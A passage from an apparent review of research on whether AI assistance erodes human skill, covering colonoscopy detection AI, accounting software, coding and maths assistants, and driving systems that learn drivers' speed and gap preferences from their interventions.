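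The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower detection, and the share of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, and the odds ratio for finding an adenoma after the AI arrived changed only from 0.70 to 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). But they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of patients.

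The more awkward change was Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This gave the clinics room for patients from the waiting list, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible confounder. Patients from the waiting list may have had less urgent symptoms and fewer adenomas. The endoscopists' working days may also have changed, and the paper has no data on how long they took to withdraw the camera, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

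Budzyń and colleagues respond to the concern about trends over time by saying that they kept the periods short and that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months. This is a fair answer, but it also makes deskilling less likely. If an experienced doctor's ability hardly changes in three months, it is surprising that using AI part of the time could reduce it by a fifth.

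The results on AI days raise a similar doubt. Endoscopists using the AI found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3 per cent. That is about three points higher than the rate without AI in the same period, but a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials cited in the paper puts the usual gain at eight points. It is also below the 28.4 per cent they achieved before they had any AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to the AI may have weakened the unassisted doctors in earlier trials too, which would have exaggerated the software's benefit. Patients that winter may instead have had fewer adenomas, which would lower detection both with and without the AI.

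The fall was also uneven. In the two clinics with the highest starting rates, detection fell from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent and from 29.4 to 21.0. In the other two, which started at 22.9 and 21.7, it fell by less than four points and less than one. Without the clinic that had the largest fall, the overall drop would be 4.5 points instead of 6.0. Unusually high rates tend to come down by themselves, and Budzyń and colleagues mention that this may have happened here.

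Even if the fall is real, it isn't clear that the endoscopists lost a skill, because they did 47 per cent of their later colonoscopies without AI and so kept practising. Budzyń and colleagues think that people who get used to AI support may become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the AI was on, and a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected computer support. Both effects are changes in how people look for abnormalities. Such changes are closer to behavioural adaptation than to forgetting, and might disappear within weeks of losing the AI.

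### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish paper, thinks more studies are needed to confirm the effect, according to Scientific American. He also co-authored *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a trial that looked for the effect in 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of 5 mm or more.

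| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). This excludes a lasting fall as large as the Polish one (0.69), but is consistent with a fall of three or four percentage points.

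Pedersen and colleagues think timing explains the disagreement. When the clinics recorded their unassisted work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. If the Polish effect fades once doctors stop using AI, both results could be right, and the effect would be a habit of relying on help that doctors expect to have again soon.

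The trial may have been a weak test of deskilling among the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, because the AI did not help them even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some of them disliked it, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who ignore a system are unlikely to lose much skill by using it. The inexperienced endoscopists did benefit from the AI, but they were still learning. Their average examination in the last phase came about 17 months after that in the first, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

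Two other colonoscopy studies also did not find a loss of skill, but each has a weakness. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held steady after AI was introduced, and the endoscopists who were best at detection kept improving. Over three years, however, growing experience could have masked a decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of six endoscopists. Those who had trained with AI detection did better in their later independent colonoscopies, but in such a small group one or two talented trainees could produce that result.

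### Seven years of accounting software

The Polish endoscopists had used AI for about three months, whereas accountants at a firm in northern Europe relied on a piece of software for seven years, until their managers withdrew it. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the firm under the name AccComp.

The accountants managed clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars, which lose value each year. The country's tax rules and bookkeeping rules treat that loss differently, so an accountant has to track the difference over many years. From 2008, a specialised program did this. The accountants typed in the purchase price and chose a method, and the program calculated the yearly loss and produced a report ready for the tax office. The accountants were still legally responsible for the figures.

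The program worked very well, and the accountants gradually stopped checking its reports before sending them off. When the tax office asked a question, one accountant copied the answer that the program suggested. Hardly anyone opened the feature that explained the program's calculations, and one accountant recalled not paying attention during training on new tax rules. "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself," she said.

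In 2015 the managers moved everything to one general accounting system, which could not manage fixed assets. The accountants went back to spreadsheets and found they no longer knew how to do the work. The colleague whose job had been to keep the team's knowledge current was unhappy with the decision and soon left. The rest relearned the task slowly by doing it.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the firm. The researchers had set out to ask about automation in general, and experienced accountants volunteered that they were struggling, which makes their accounts more believable than answers to a leading question. But the interviews began a year after the software was withdrawn, and nobody tested the accountants in 2008 or 2016. There was also no similar firm without the software for comparison. Tax law had changed in the meantime, so some of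 what the accountants didn't know was new material they had never learned.

The accountants also differed in experience. Sue (a pseudonym) had 15 years at the firm and extensive experience with fixed assets, so she is the clearest case of deskilling. Two others joined the department at about the time the program arrived and never knew the harder cases as well as she did, so their lack of skill is partly a failure to acquire it.

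Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle. Relying on the program made the work lighter, and its reliability made people complacent. They paid less attention, their skill faded, and the task became harder to do by hand, which gave them more reason to rely on the program. Bainbridge blamed a lack of practice, but these accountants had training sessions and an explanation feature, and they gave up both because nothing was going wrong. Offering people a chance to practise may not be enough if they see no reason to take it.

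*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) had already reported that the loss stayed hidden until the firm withdrew the program. The accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught the team off guard (Rinta-Kahila, 2024). Seven years of saved time may well have been worth a painful period of relearning, since mistakes in this job can be corrected later.

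### Learning to program with an assistant

The accountants' story doesn't show how they would have fared without the software. Experiments that randomly assign people to use AI can answer that kind of question, although most so far have covered only minutes or hours.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had been coding for seven years or more. All had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

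The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to the summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is clear on either figure (*d* = 0.74, *p* = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance.

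The largest gap was on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors, a median of three against one with AI, and had to fix them alone. They probably learned most from errors specific to Trio, which they could not fix without understanding how the library worked.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

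| Way of using the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
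| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33 per cent. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69 per cent, which was roughly the same as people without AI. Nobody assigned them to these styles, so the difference may partly reflect who they were. A curious programmer is more likely to ask for an explanation and would probably have learned more anyway.

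The programmers took the quiz minutes after the task, and they had no job that depended on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin had also told them to work as fast as possible, which gave them a reason to delegate to the AI. The experiment therefore shows what can happen in a first hour of using a library with AI, but not whether the gap would persist over months of using it at work.

### Fifteen minutes of help with fractions

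*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with even shorter sessions but 1,222 participants in total. People in the United States, recruited online, solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. About half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant (OpenAI's GPT-5) that already had the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how they did.

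| Task | People analysed | Solved: had AI | Solved: no AI | Skipped: had AI | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The top row overstates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. Because the AI supplied answers, this removed only 3 per cent of the people who had it, compared with 26 per cent of those who didn't, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the improved version, Liu and colleagues screened people with an unassisted pretest instead. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of solutions and removed it when the other group lost the AI, in case the change of screen was itself disruptive. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 (*d* = −0.20),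 and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

A six-point gap after 15 minutes is still notable, and the reading experiment found a larger one. Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why people gave up more often. Instant answers may lead people to expect problems to take less time, which makes working without help feel harder. People who never struggle through a problem may also not learn what they can manage alone.

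In the improved fractions experiment, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the comparison group's 77 per cent. This looks like the pattern among the programmers. However, the 37 people who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89 per cent, well above the comparison group, which had also worked unaided. The AI cannot have caused that difference, so the people who chose not to use it were probably more able or more motivated. The same kind of selection may have made the answer-seekers look worse. The three groups had similar scores on the easy pretest, but it had only three simple fractions, too few to measure ability well.

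Other trials have found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to AI during a study session scored higher on a later test than students who did not, and part of the gain remained after a week. A session without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of a standard deviation more. The researchers note that students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the test immediately after the session, which may have inflated the early gain.

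This appears to be the experiment that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) credits to Contractor and Reyes, which had 211 participants and supervised tests. According to that review, the gains went mostly to people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. The review also describes a trial by Fan and colleagues in which ChatGPT improved students' essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned.

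The average effect of AI on learning can be positive or negative, and it seems to depend on what the task encourages people to leave to the AI. A student who has to understand a topic for a test has a reason to ask for explanations, while someone who earns the same fee whether or not they can add fractions has little reason to do more than take the answer.

### From screens to steering

The hospital and accounting studies follow experienced people doing their real jobs over months or years, but neither can rule out other causes. The randomised trials can isolate the effect of the AI, but they mostly test whether people learn something new. The programmers had never seen Trio, so they had no skill in it to lose. The adults doing fractions had learned them at school, and they missed at most a few minutes of revision by using the AI. In driving, the closest equivalent is a learner who uses lane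 centring from the start.

The Polish result, if it holds up, is most relevant to the skill of looking. The endoscopists still steered the camera themselves and the software only pointed things out, so the nearest equivalent in a car is a blind-spot or collision warning. Drivers who grow used to such warnings may search less carefully in a car without them, as one of the Australian interviewees described. The study provides little evidence about handling. Its only measure related to manual control is how often the endoscopist failed to reach the far end of the large bowel, which happened in 4 of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and 8 of 648 after. Those numbers are too small to show a change.

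Drivers using lane centring are more like the programmers who delegated than those who asked questions. A person using a chat assistant decides with each request how much to hand over, whereas lane centring does all the steering while it is on. Shen and Tamkin expect more automatic coding tools to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because the user has less to do. A driver could stay engaged by predicting what the car will do next and checking, but none of these trials tested anything like that.

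Drivers may also give up early. They can't skip a bend, but if they find an hour of manual driving tiring, they can switch the automation back on, and the next hour of manual driving will seem even more tiring. The AAA volunteers tended to switch the automation off when the driving was demanding, but they had all learned to drive without it.

Driving researchers could copy the method used in the Polish clinics. A company with a fleet of cars could turn lane centring on for some dates and off for others, and log how steadily each driver holds the lane on the days without it. It would need to record the same measure for several months before introducing lane centring, and keep a control group without it throughout, which the Polish study lacked. If the company then withdrew the system from everyone, as the Norwegian trial did, a few more months of records would show whether any loss of skill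 lasted.

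## How a driving system can learn its user's preferences during use

A driver who presses the accelerator because cruise control is taking a familiar bend too slowly shows the car that they prefer a higher speed there. Cruise control usually keeps no record of this, so the driver has to press the pedal again at the same bend the next day. A car that kept a record could take the bend faster by itself.

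### Settings, fitted models and continued updating

The simplest way to fit a car to its driver is to let the driver choose the settings. Cruise control commonly offers a few following distances. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) has speed profiles, and it saves the driver's preferred way of arriving at each destination, such as the driveway or the kerb, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9* release notes. The car stores such settings but infers nothing from how the person drives.

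Engineers can record a person driving by hand and fit a model that infers the person's habits, such as the usual gap to the car in front or the usual strength of braking. The assistance then imitates those habits. Most research on personalised assistance works this way, according to Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, a paper led by engineers at Porsche. They object that the model usually stays fixed once the recordings end, and that it assumes people want their car to drive as they do, a point on which studies disagree.

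A driving system can keep learning the driver's preferences from what the driver does while the assistance is running. A press of the pedal is evidence that the driver disliked what the car was doing at that point.

### Learning how far behind to follow

*Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2023), from the University of California, Riverside, and Toyota's American research arm, describes an earlier system that combined a fitted model with continued updating. This cruise control learns how far a driver likes to stay behind the car in front, and keeps a table with one preferred gap for each speed.

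The first version of the table comes from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward, which is a rule that scores each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. The inverse method starts with the driver's behaviour, assumes it is close to the best by the driver's own standards, and searches for the reward that would make it so.

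In car-following, two numbers describe the situation: the car's speed *v* and its gap *g* to the car in front. Zhao and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of preset features of those two numbers, so the algorithm only has to find the weights:

r(v, g) = α₁φ₁(v, g) + α₂φ₂(v, g) + …

The score for a whole drive is the total of these rewards over time. Once the algorithm has the weights, the preferred gap at each speed is the value of *g* that gives the highest reward, and a filter smooths the resulting table.

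Averaging the recorded gaps would confuse the gap a driver wants with the gap they happen to have, though it would be simpler. Suppose a driver likes to stay 35 metres behind the car in front at 72 km/h. That car pulls away, the gap opens to 60 metres, and the driver spends ten seconds closing it. An average would include the gaps from those ten seconds as if the driver had wanted them. Inverse reinforcement learning takes into account that the driver was trying to get back to 35 metres.

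The table then changes during the drive. The driver presses the accelerator to shorten the gap or the brake to lengthen it. When they release the pedal, the algorithm ignores the takeover if it was too short to mean much. Otherwise it uses the current gap as the new preference for the current speed, with an adjustment if the car is still closing on the one ahead. It also smooths the neighbouring entries, so a correction at 70 km/h slightly shifts the gap at 65 and 75. Every entry stays between a fixed minimum and maximum. After the trip, a server uses the takeovers to refine the reward.

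Five people tested the system in a simulator built from a game engine and a gaming steering wheel. They first drove by hand in four five-minute scenarios to supply the training data. They then tried four versions of cruise control, in both familiar and unfamiliar traffic. The basic version kept a constant gap, which the driver set to one, three or four seconds.

| Version | Share of time on a pedal | Takeovers per minute |
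|---|---|---|
| Fixed gap | 20.3% | 10.7 |
| Fixed gap, updated live | 8.2% | 6.3 |
| Gap table learned from manual driving | 14.5% | 6.4 |
| Learned table, updated live | 7.5% | 4.1 |

Most of the drop in pedal time came from the live updates, which reduced it from 20.3 to 8.2 per cent without any model of the driver. Starting from the learned table reduced it by less than one more percentage point. The table did help reduce the number of takeovers, but it was unreliable on its own. In three of the ten combinations of driver and traffic, people spent more time on the pedals with the table alone than with the fixed gap. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model trained offline can fail when the traffic or the driver's mood changes.

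The complete system did not suit every driver either. In unfamiliar traffic, one driver used a pedal 11.2 per cent of the time with it, compared with 6.7 per cent with the fixed gap. The trial had only five drivers, so a larger one could easily reverse the order of the two live versions, but updating is probably better than not updating.

### What counts as a mistake

Zhao's algorithm uses the moment when the driver lets go of the pedal. The moments before the driver steps in are also informative, because something was going wrong.

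Expert intervention learning, which Spencer and colleagues published in 2022, learns from both a person's interventions and the time between them. Schwager and colleagues explain how it divides a drive into good and bad states. Stretches in which the person leaves the machine alone count as good, on the assumption that the person would otherwise have stepped in. But the bad states begin shortly before the person takes over, because people take time to react to a mistake. They end shortly before the person hands back control, because the early part of a correction is mostly a recovery from trouble, which the machine shouldn't copy. Training then makes the machine more likely to repeat what it did in the good states and less likely to repeat what it did in the bad ones.

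Suppose a machine drives for a minute, and a person takes over from second 30 to second 34 by moving one foot. With a margin of one second, this labels the stretch from second 29 to second 33 as bad and the rest of the minute as good.

The method's weak point is its assumption that drivers approve of whatever they don't correct. In the IIHS trial, the drivers who used Pilot Assist most were distracted for about a third of the time it was on, and a driver who is eating lunch may not object to slightly late braking. Drivers also take time to intervene. In the Leeds simulator, drivers who were supervising the car responded to hazards 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later than drivers who were steering. If the system excludes only the half second before an intervention, it records part of the mistake as approved behaviour. Schwager and colleagues add that methods of this kind need a consistent expert, and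 ordinary drivers are not consistent.

A driving system can also use takeovers to learn which regions to avoid. Hu, Lei and colleagues (2024) apply this to automatic lane changes in *Accelerating the Evolution of Personalized Automated Lane Change through Lesson Learning*. Their system keeps a zone in which the driver has tended not to intervene. After each takeover, it redraws the zone and adjusts the reward it uses to plan the car's path, which must stay inside the zone. The zone is measured relative to the surrounding cars, so the system can reuse it in new traffic, which made learning 24 per cent more efficient.

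The system needed an average of 13.8 rounds of learning before the takeovers stopped. Hu and colleagues call this fast, and it is fast compared with collecting many hours of manual driving. But they ran the tests in simulation. Because a takeover triggers each round, a real owner might have to correct about 14 lane changes, and some owners would switch the function off long before that.

### The Porsche algorithm, step by step

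Schwager and colleagues began with a Level 1 system already on sale, a cruise control that uses a map of the road ahead. The driver steers. When the speed limit drops, the car slows beforehand so that it passes the sign at exactly the new speed. When the limit rises, the car accelerates only after passing the sign. It chooses a speed for each bend from the bend's curvature and never plans to exceed the legal limit. The driver can override the system with either pedal, or use a lever to raise or lower the set speed, for instance by 5 km/h. The standard version keeps none of these corrections for the next drive.

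The same group had earlier studied how people use this cruise control on real roads. Drivers usually intervened because they wanted a different speed, not because of other traffic. Those who intervened more often were less satisfied. Individual drivers also intervened repeatedly in the same few bends but not in similar ones. A general rule such as "this driver likes to corner faster" would therefore be wrong in many places. The new algorithm changes the planned speed only where the driver has intervened.

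In an invented example, a car is approaching a lower speed limit. Without the driver's input, it would be doing 90 km/h at the 50-metre mark, 80 at 100 metres and 70 from 150 metres onwards. The driver thinks it is slowing too early, presses the accelerator at 100 metres and holds 80 km/h until 200 metres.

The algorithm first stretches the intervention backwards, because the driver was dissatisfied before their foot moved. Each recorded point moves back by a fraction α of its distance from the end of the intervention:

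new position = old position − α × (end position − old position)

Schwager and colleagues set α to 0.5 after looking at data from earlier studies. With this value, the intervention from 100 to 200 metres starts at 50 metres, since 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 50. The point at 150 metres moves to 125, and the end stays at 200. The start can move back by at most the distance the car covers in three seconds, so that a long press of the pedal does not overwrite too much of the road before it. At a steady speed, this limit applies to any intervention longer than six seconds. For safety, the algorithm also stretches interventions less near sharp bends.

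The second step removes a jump in speed. The stretched intervention starts at 50 metres with a speed of 80 km/h, but the car was travelling at 90 km/h there. The algorithm adds the missing 10 km/h at the start and reduces this addition evenly to zero by the end. The driver's profile now falls from 90 km/h at 50 metres to 85 km/h at 125 metres and 80 km/h at 200 metres.

In the third step, the algorithm averages this profile with the car's original plan. People who are annoyed with a machine tend to overcorrect, so Schwager and colleagues assume that the driver changes the speed in the right direction but by too much.

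| Distance | Original plan | Driver's speed, stretched and aligned | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 90 km/h | 90 km/h | 90 km/h |
| 100 m | 80 km/h | 86.7 km/h | 83.3 km/h |
| 125 m | 75 km/h | 85 km/h | 80 km/h |
| 150 m | 70 km/h | 83.3 km/h | 76.7 km/h |
| 200 m | 70 km/h | 80 km/h | 75 km/h |

Finally, a Savitzky-Golay filter smooths the new plan. At each position, it fits a parabola to the nearby points and uses the parabola's value there, which removes kinks and keeps the overall shape. The car now slows later and more gently. In the earlier road study, a driver who had pressed the accelerator four times in a row before two reductions in the speed limit said they had wanted exactly this. Replaying the four presses would have made the ride jerky.

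The new plan becomes the base for the next drive, and the driver can correct it again. If the base speed on a stretch of road is 80 km/h and the driver demonstrates 100 on every trip, the planned speed rises to 90, then 95, then 97.5. Each trip halves the remaining difference, so after five trips the plan is within 1 km/h of the demonstrated speed. A driver who is happy with 95 will stop pressing the pedal once the plan reaches that speed, and it will stay there.

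The algorithm copies changes to the set speed directly, without any of these steps, presumably because a speed chosen with a lever needs less interpretation than the use of a pedal. If the driver moves the lever shortly after a new speed limit, the algorithm applies the change to the whole stretch under that limit. The learned speeds can exceed the legal limit, although the standard version's planned speeds never do.

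### Forty-three people in a simulator

To test the algorithm, the team recruited 43 people from various departments of one company, all regular users of driver assistance. They sat in a car cockpit on a moving platform and drove a winding 4.5 km country road, which took about three and a half minutes. After two practice drives, each person drove twice with the standard system, intervening as they liked, and once without intervening, then filled in questionnaires. They repeated these three drives and the questionnaires with the adaptive system, which started from the interventions in the second standard drive and updated itself after each further one. Participants knew that the systems adjusted to drivers in some way, but not how the two differed.

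| Measure | Standard | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the car's speeds (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Time under any intervention | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Time on a pedal | 22.32% | 12.04% |
| Time with a changed set speed | 39.76% | 12.42% |

Forty participants preferred the adaptive system's speeds, and three preferred the standard ones. On general satisfaction, 34 rated the adaptive system higher, six rated it lower, and three gave both the same score.

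The fall in intervention time from 55 to 23 per cent overstates how much effort drivers were spared. A driver who moves the lever for a second counts as intervening for as long as the new set speed lasts, which might be a minute. The adaptive system carries the change over to the next drive, where it no longer counts as intervention, so saving one movement of the lever can cut the measured time by a minute. Pedal time is closer to the actual effort, and it fell by a little under half.

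Everyone drove the standard system first, because the adaptive one needed their interventions to learn from. By the time they reached the adaptive system, they had driven the same road five times, and they may have intervened less because they knew the road, had got used to the simulator or were getting bored. A group who drove the standard system all six times would have helped to control for this, just as the German convoy experiment dealt with a similar problem by adding a group who drove by hand throughout. The two practice drives probably removed some of the effect of familiarity, and people rated the adaptive system's speeds much higher, so the algorithm very likely explains some of the drop in interventions, though how much is uncertain. The participants may also have been inclined to favour a colleague's project.

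Drivers were still intervening after the last update. Schwager and colleagues do not know whether the interventions would ever stop, because an hour in a simulator was too short to find out.

The most common complaint was that the adaptive system did not show why it chose a speed. The display might show a speed limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of something the driver had done on an earlier lap. People asked for an icon or a line of text to explain the difference. Several said the lack of explanation was their main reason for rating the standard system higher overall, although they preferred the adaptive system's speeds.

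The other complaint was that the system learned from every intervention, including unintended ones, and the people affected found it difficult and irritating to get rid of what it had learned. The averaging step may be part of the cause, because a single slip takes several trips to undo. Suppose a driver's foot slips and takes the car to 100 km/h where the base speed is 80. The car plans 90 on the next trip. If the driver keeps holding it at 80, it plans 85 on the trip after that, then 82.5. A driver who corrects the speed with the brake also has to switch the cruise control back on every time.

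Schwager and colleagues propose that a real car should first sort interventions by their cause, then collect them over several drives and change its speed only where the driver intervenes consistently. In separate work, the group has trained neural networks to tell voluntary interventions from necessary ones. The proposed approach should filter out most slips, but the driver has to correct the car more times before anything changes, and the system was meant to remove the nuisance of repeated corrections.

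### What production cars learn

In *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Fridman (2018) distinguishes two ways to use data from drivers: fleet learning, which improves the software that every car receives, and individual learning, which changes one car for one driver. Fridman, then at MIT, wanted each car to become different from every other car, starting with its owner's first drive. As far as Fridman knew, the few systems that learned from drivers in 2018, such as Tesla's Autopilot, used what they learned to update the shared software.

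Tesla still does most of its learning this way. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page on how its system departs from a United Nations regulation, describes a neural network that learns to imitate safe, high-quality human driving. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*, after a driver takes over, the car asks them to select a reason on the screen to help Tesla improve the system. The answer goes towards a later update for everyone, so an owner who brakes at the same bend every morning cannot count on that braking to change how their own car takes the bend.

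In July 2026, Elon Musk told a user whose car kept leaving the carpool lane too early that Tesla's cars would gradually remember what each owner does and adjust to them. According to 赵 (2026), *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了！马斯克剧透智驾新进展，正个性化学习车主驾驶偏好*, Tesla had not said whether the learning would happen in the car or on its servers, or whether two people sharing a car could each have their own preferences.

Version 15 of Tesla's FSD software, which reached its first customers on 21 November, learns a few of its user's preferences. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reported that Musk said the wide release would follow in December. In the release notes, only the choice of parking spot and the slowdown for speed cameras draw on a single owner's behaviour. The new navigation model learns from the routes that the whole fleet prefers.

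Tesla's speed-camera function is similar to the Porsche algorithm, though simpler. Both tie what they learn to a place, but Tesla's changes nothing until the second cancellation, so one accidental pedal press has no lasting effect. It also stores only a yes or a no for each camera. According to the notes that Teslarati reproduced, owners can delete a saved camera from a menu, whereas participants in the Porsche trial had to correct a mistake through further driving.

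Volkswagen uses both kinds of learning in one function, Travel Assist. It normally keeps the car in the middle of the lane, but according to Volkswagen it adapts to the driver's style and can keep further to the left or right. A version with "swarm data" downloads information that other cars have gathered, and can then hold the lane when only one lane marking is visible. The car uses the other cars' data to locate the lane, and the driver's habits affect where in the lane it drives.

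| Function | What it adjusts | Whose behaviour it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla arrival options | Where the car stops at a destination | A setting the owner chose |
| Tesla speed-camera slowdown | Whether the car slows at a given camera | The owner's, after two cancellations |
| Tesla parking | Which spot the car picks | The owner's parking history |
| Tesla navigation, start and end of trip | The route | The fleet's |
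| Volkswagen Travel Assist | Position within the lane | The driver's |
| Travel Assist with swarm data | Lane keeping where markings are poor | The fleet's |
| Kia Smart Cruise Control | Gap, acceleration and response speed | The driver's, when driving by hand |

Kia's system has the longest history of learning from individual drivers. Hyundai, its parent group, announced the technology as a cruise control that learns the driver's patterns and then drives the same way. Hilliard (2019) reported in *Hyundai brings AI to adaptive cruise control* that sensors sent data to the car's central computer, which worked out the driver's style. The system therefore learned on board and didn't need a fleet.

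Kia's owner's manual describes the current function on a page titled *Based on driving style*. The car learns how much distance the driver leaves to the car ahead, how strongly they accelerate and how quickly they respond, and it keeps updating these as they drive. The driver can also adjust the style by hand. The manual warns that the cruise control may behave differently with the function switched on, even when the displayed levels are the same. Owners may therefore be confused in the same way as the people in the Porsche trial, because the display does not fully explain what the car does.

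A car that learns from manual driving can also copy temporary changes in it. In the simulator experiments on car-following, drivers left shorter gaps for a while after using automation that followed closely. A cruise control that was learning during this period could store the shorter gap, use it on the next automated stretch, and so encourage the driver to follow even more closely. No study appears to have tested for this feedback loop. Manufacturers may well filter out such periods, and a driver who noticed the shorter gap could reset it by hand.

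Kia's cruise control learns "only when the driver drives the vehicle". An owner who uses it on every trip therefore gives it little to learn from, and it keeps imitating how they drove when they last drove by hand. The Porsche algorithm learns while the cruise control is on, so it can keep adjusting to someone who rarely chooses a speed themselves.

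## Trials of assistance designed to build the operator's skill

Kia's cruise control and the Porsche algorithm use what they learn about drivers to reduce the drivers' work, but an assistant could use similar information to give its operator more to do when practice is safe and useful. Aviation researchers tried a simple version of this in the early 1990s, handing a task back to the operator for ten minutes at a time. More recent systems stay on and adjust how much they help so that the person keeps learning.

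### Ten minutes of manual work

Adaptive automation adjusts how much of a task it does as the task goes on. For instance, it may switch off at a set time or when the operator seems to have stopped paying attention. The US Navy funded early research on the idea, mainly to keep fighter pilots' workload manageable.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested whether briefly returning an automated task to people could keep them alert. Participants worked on a simple flight simulation for three 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while the automation monitored the engines, and they had to catch the engine faults it missed. In the middle of the second session, some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes before the automation resumed it.

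*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) collects the Navy programme's papers, including an earlier account of this work with 18 participants who were not pilots. In the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught about 35 per cent of the faults that the automation missed. Everyone in one group then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only those who had been missing too many faults did so, and the control group never did. Afterwards, the first two groups averaged about 62 per cent, significantly more than the control group. People in a similar experiment who did all three tasks by hand caught over 75 per cent, so the ten minutes of manual work recovered roughly two-thirds of the loss. Experienced pilots also improved, from a higher starting level.

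The improvement faded as the automation kept running. In a further experiment, participants got the engine task back twice, in the middle of the second and third sessions, and detection stayed better than at the start. The higher the standard an operator has to meet, the more often the system would have to hand the task back. Very frequent switching might do harm, according to another paper in Morrison's collection, though probably less if the operator decides when to switch.

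These experiments measured how well people noticed the automation's mistakes, not how well they could do the task themselves. The fading suggests that the ten-minute handback restored attention rather than skill, since a skill would not have worn off within half an hour. In the terms used for drivers, it brought people back into the loop. Daily handbacks over a year might also slow deskilling, but nobody in the programme tested that.

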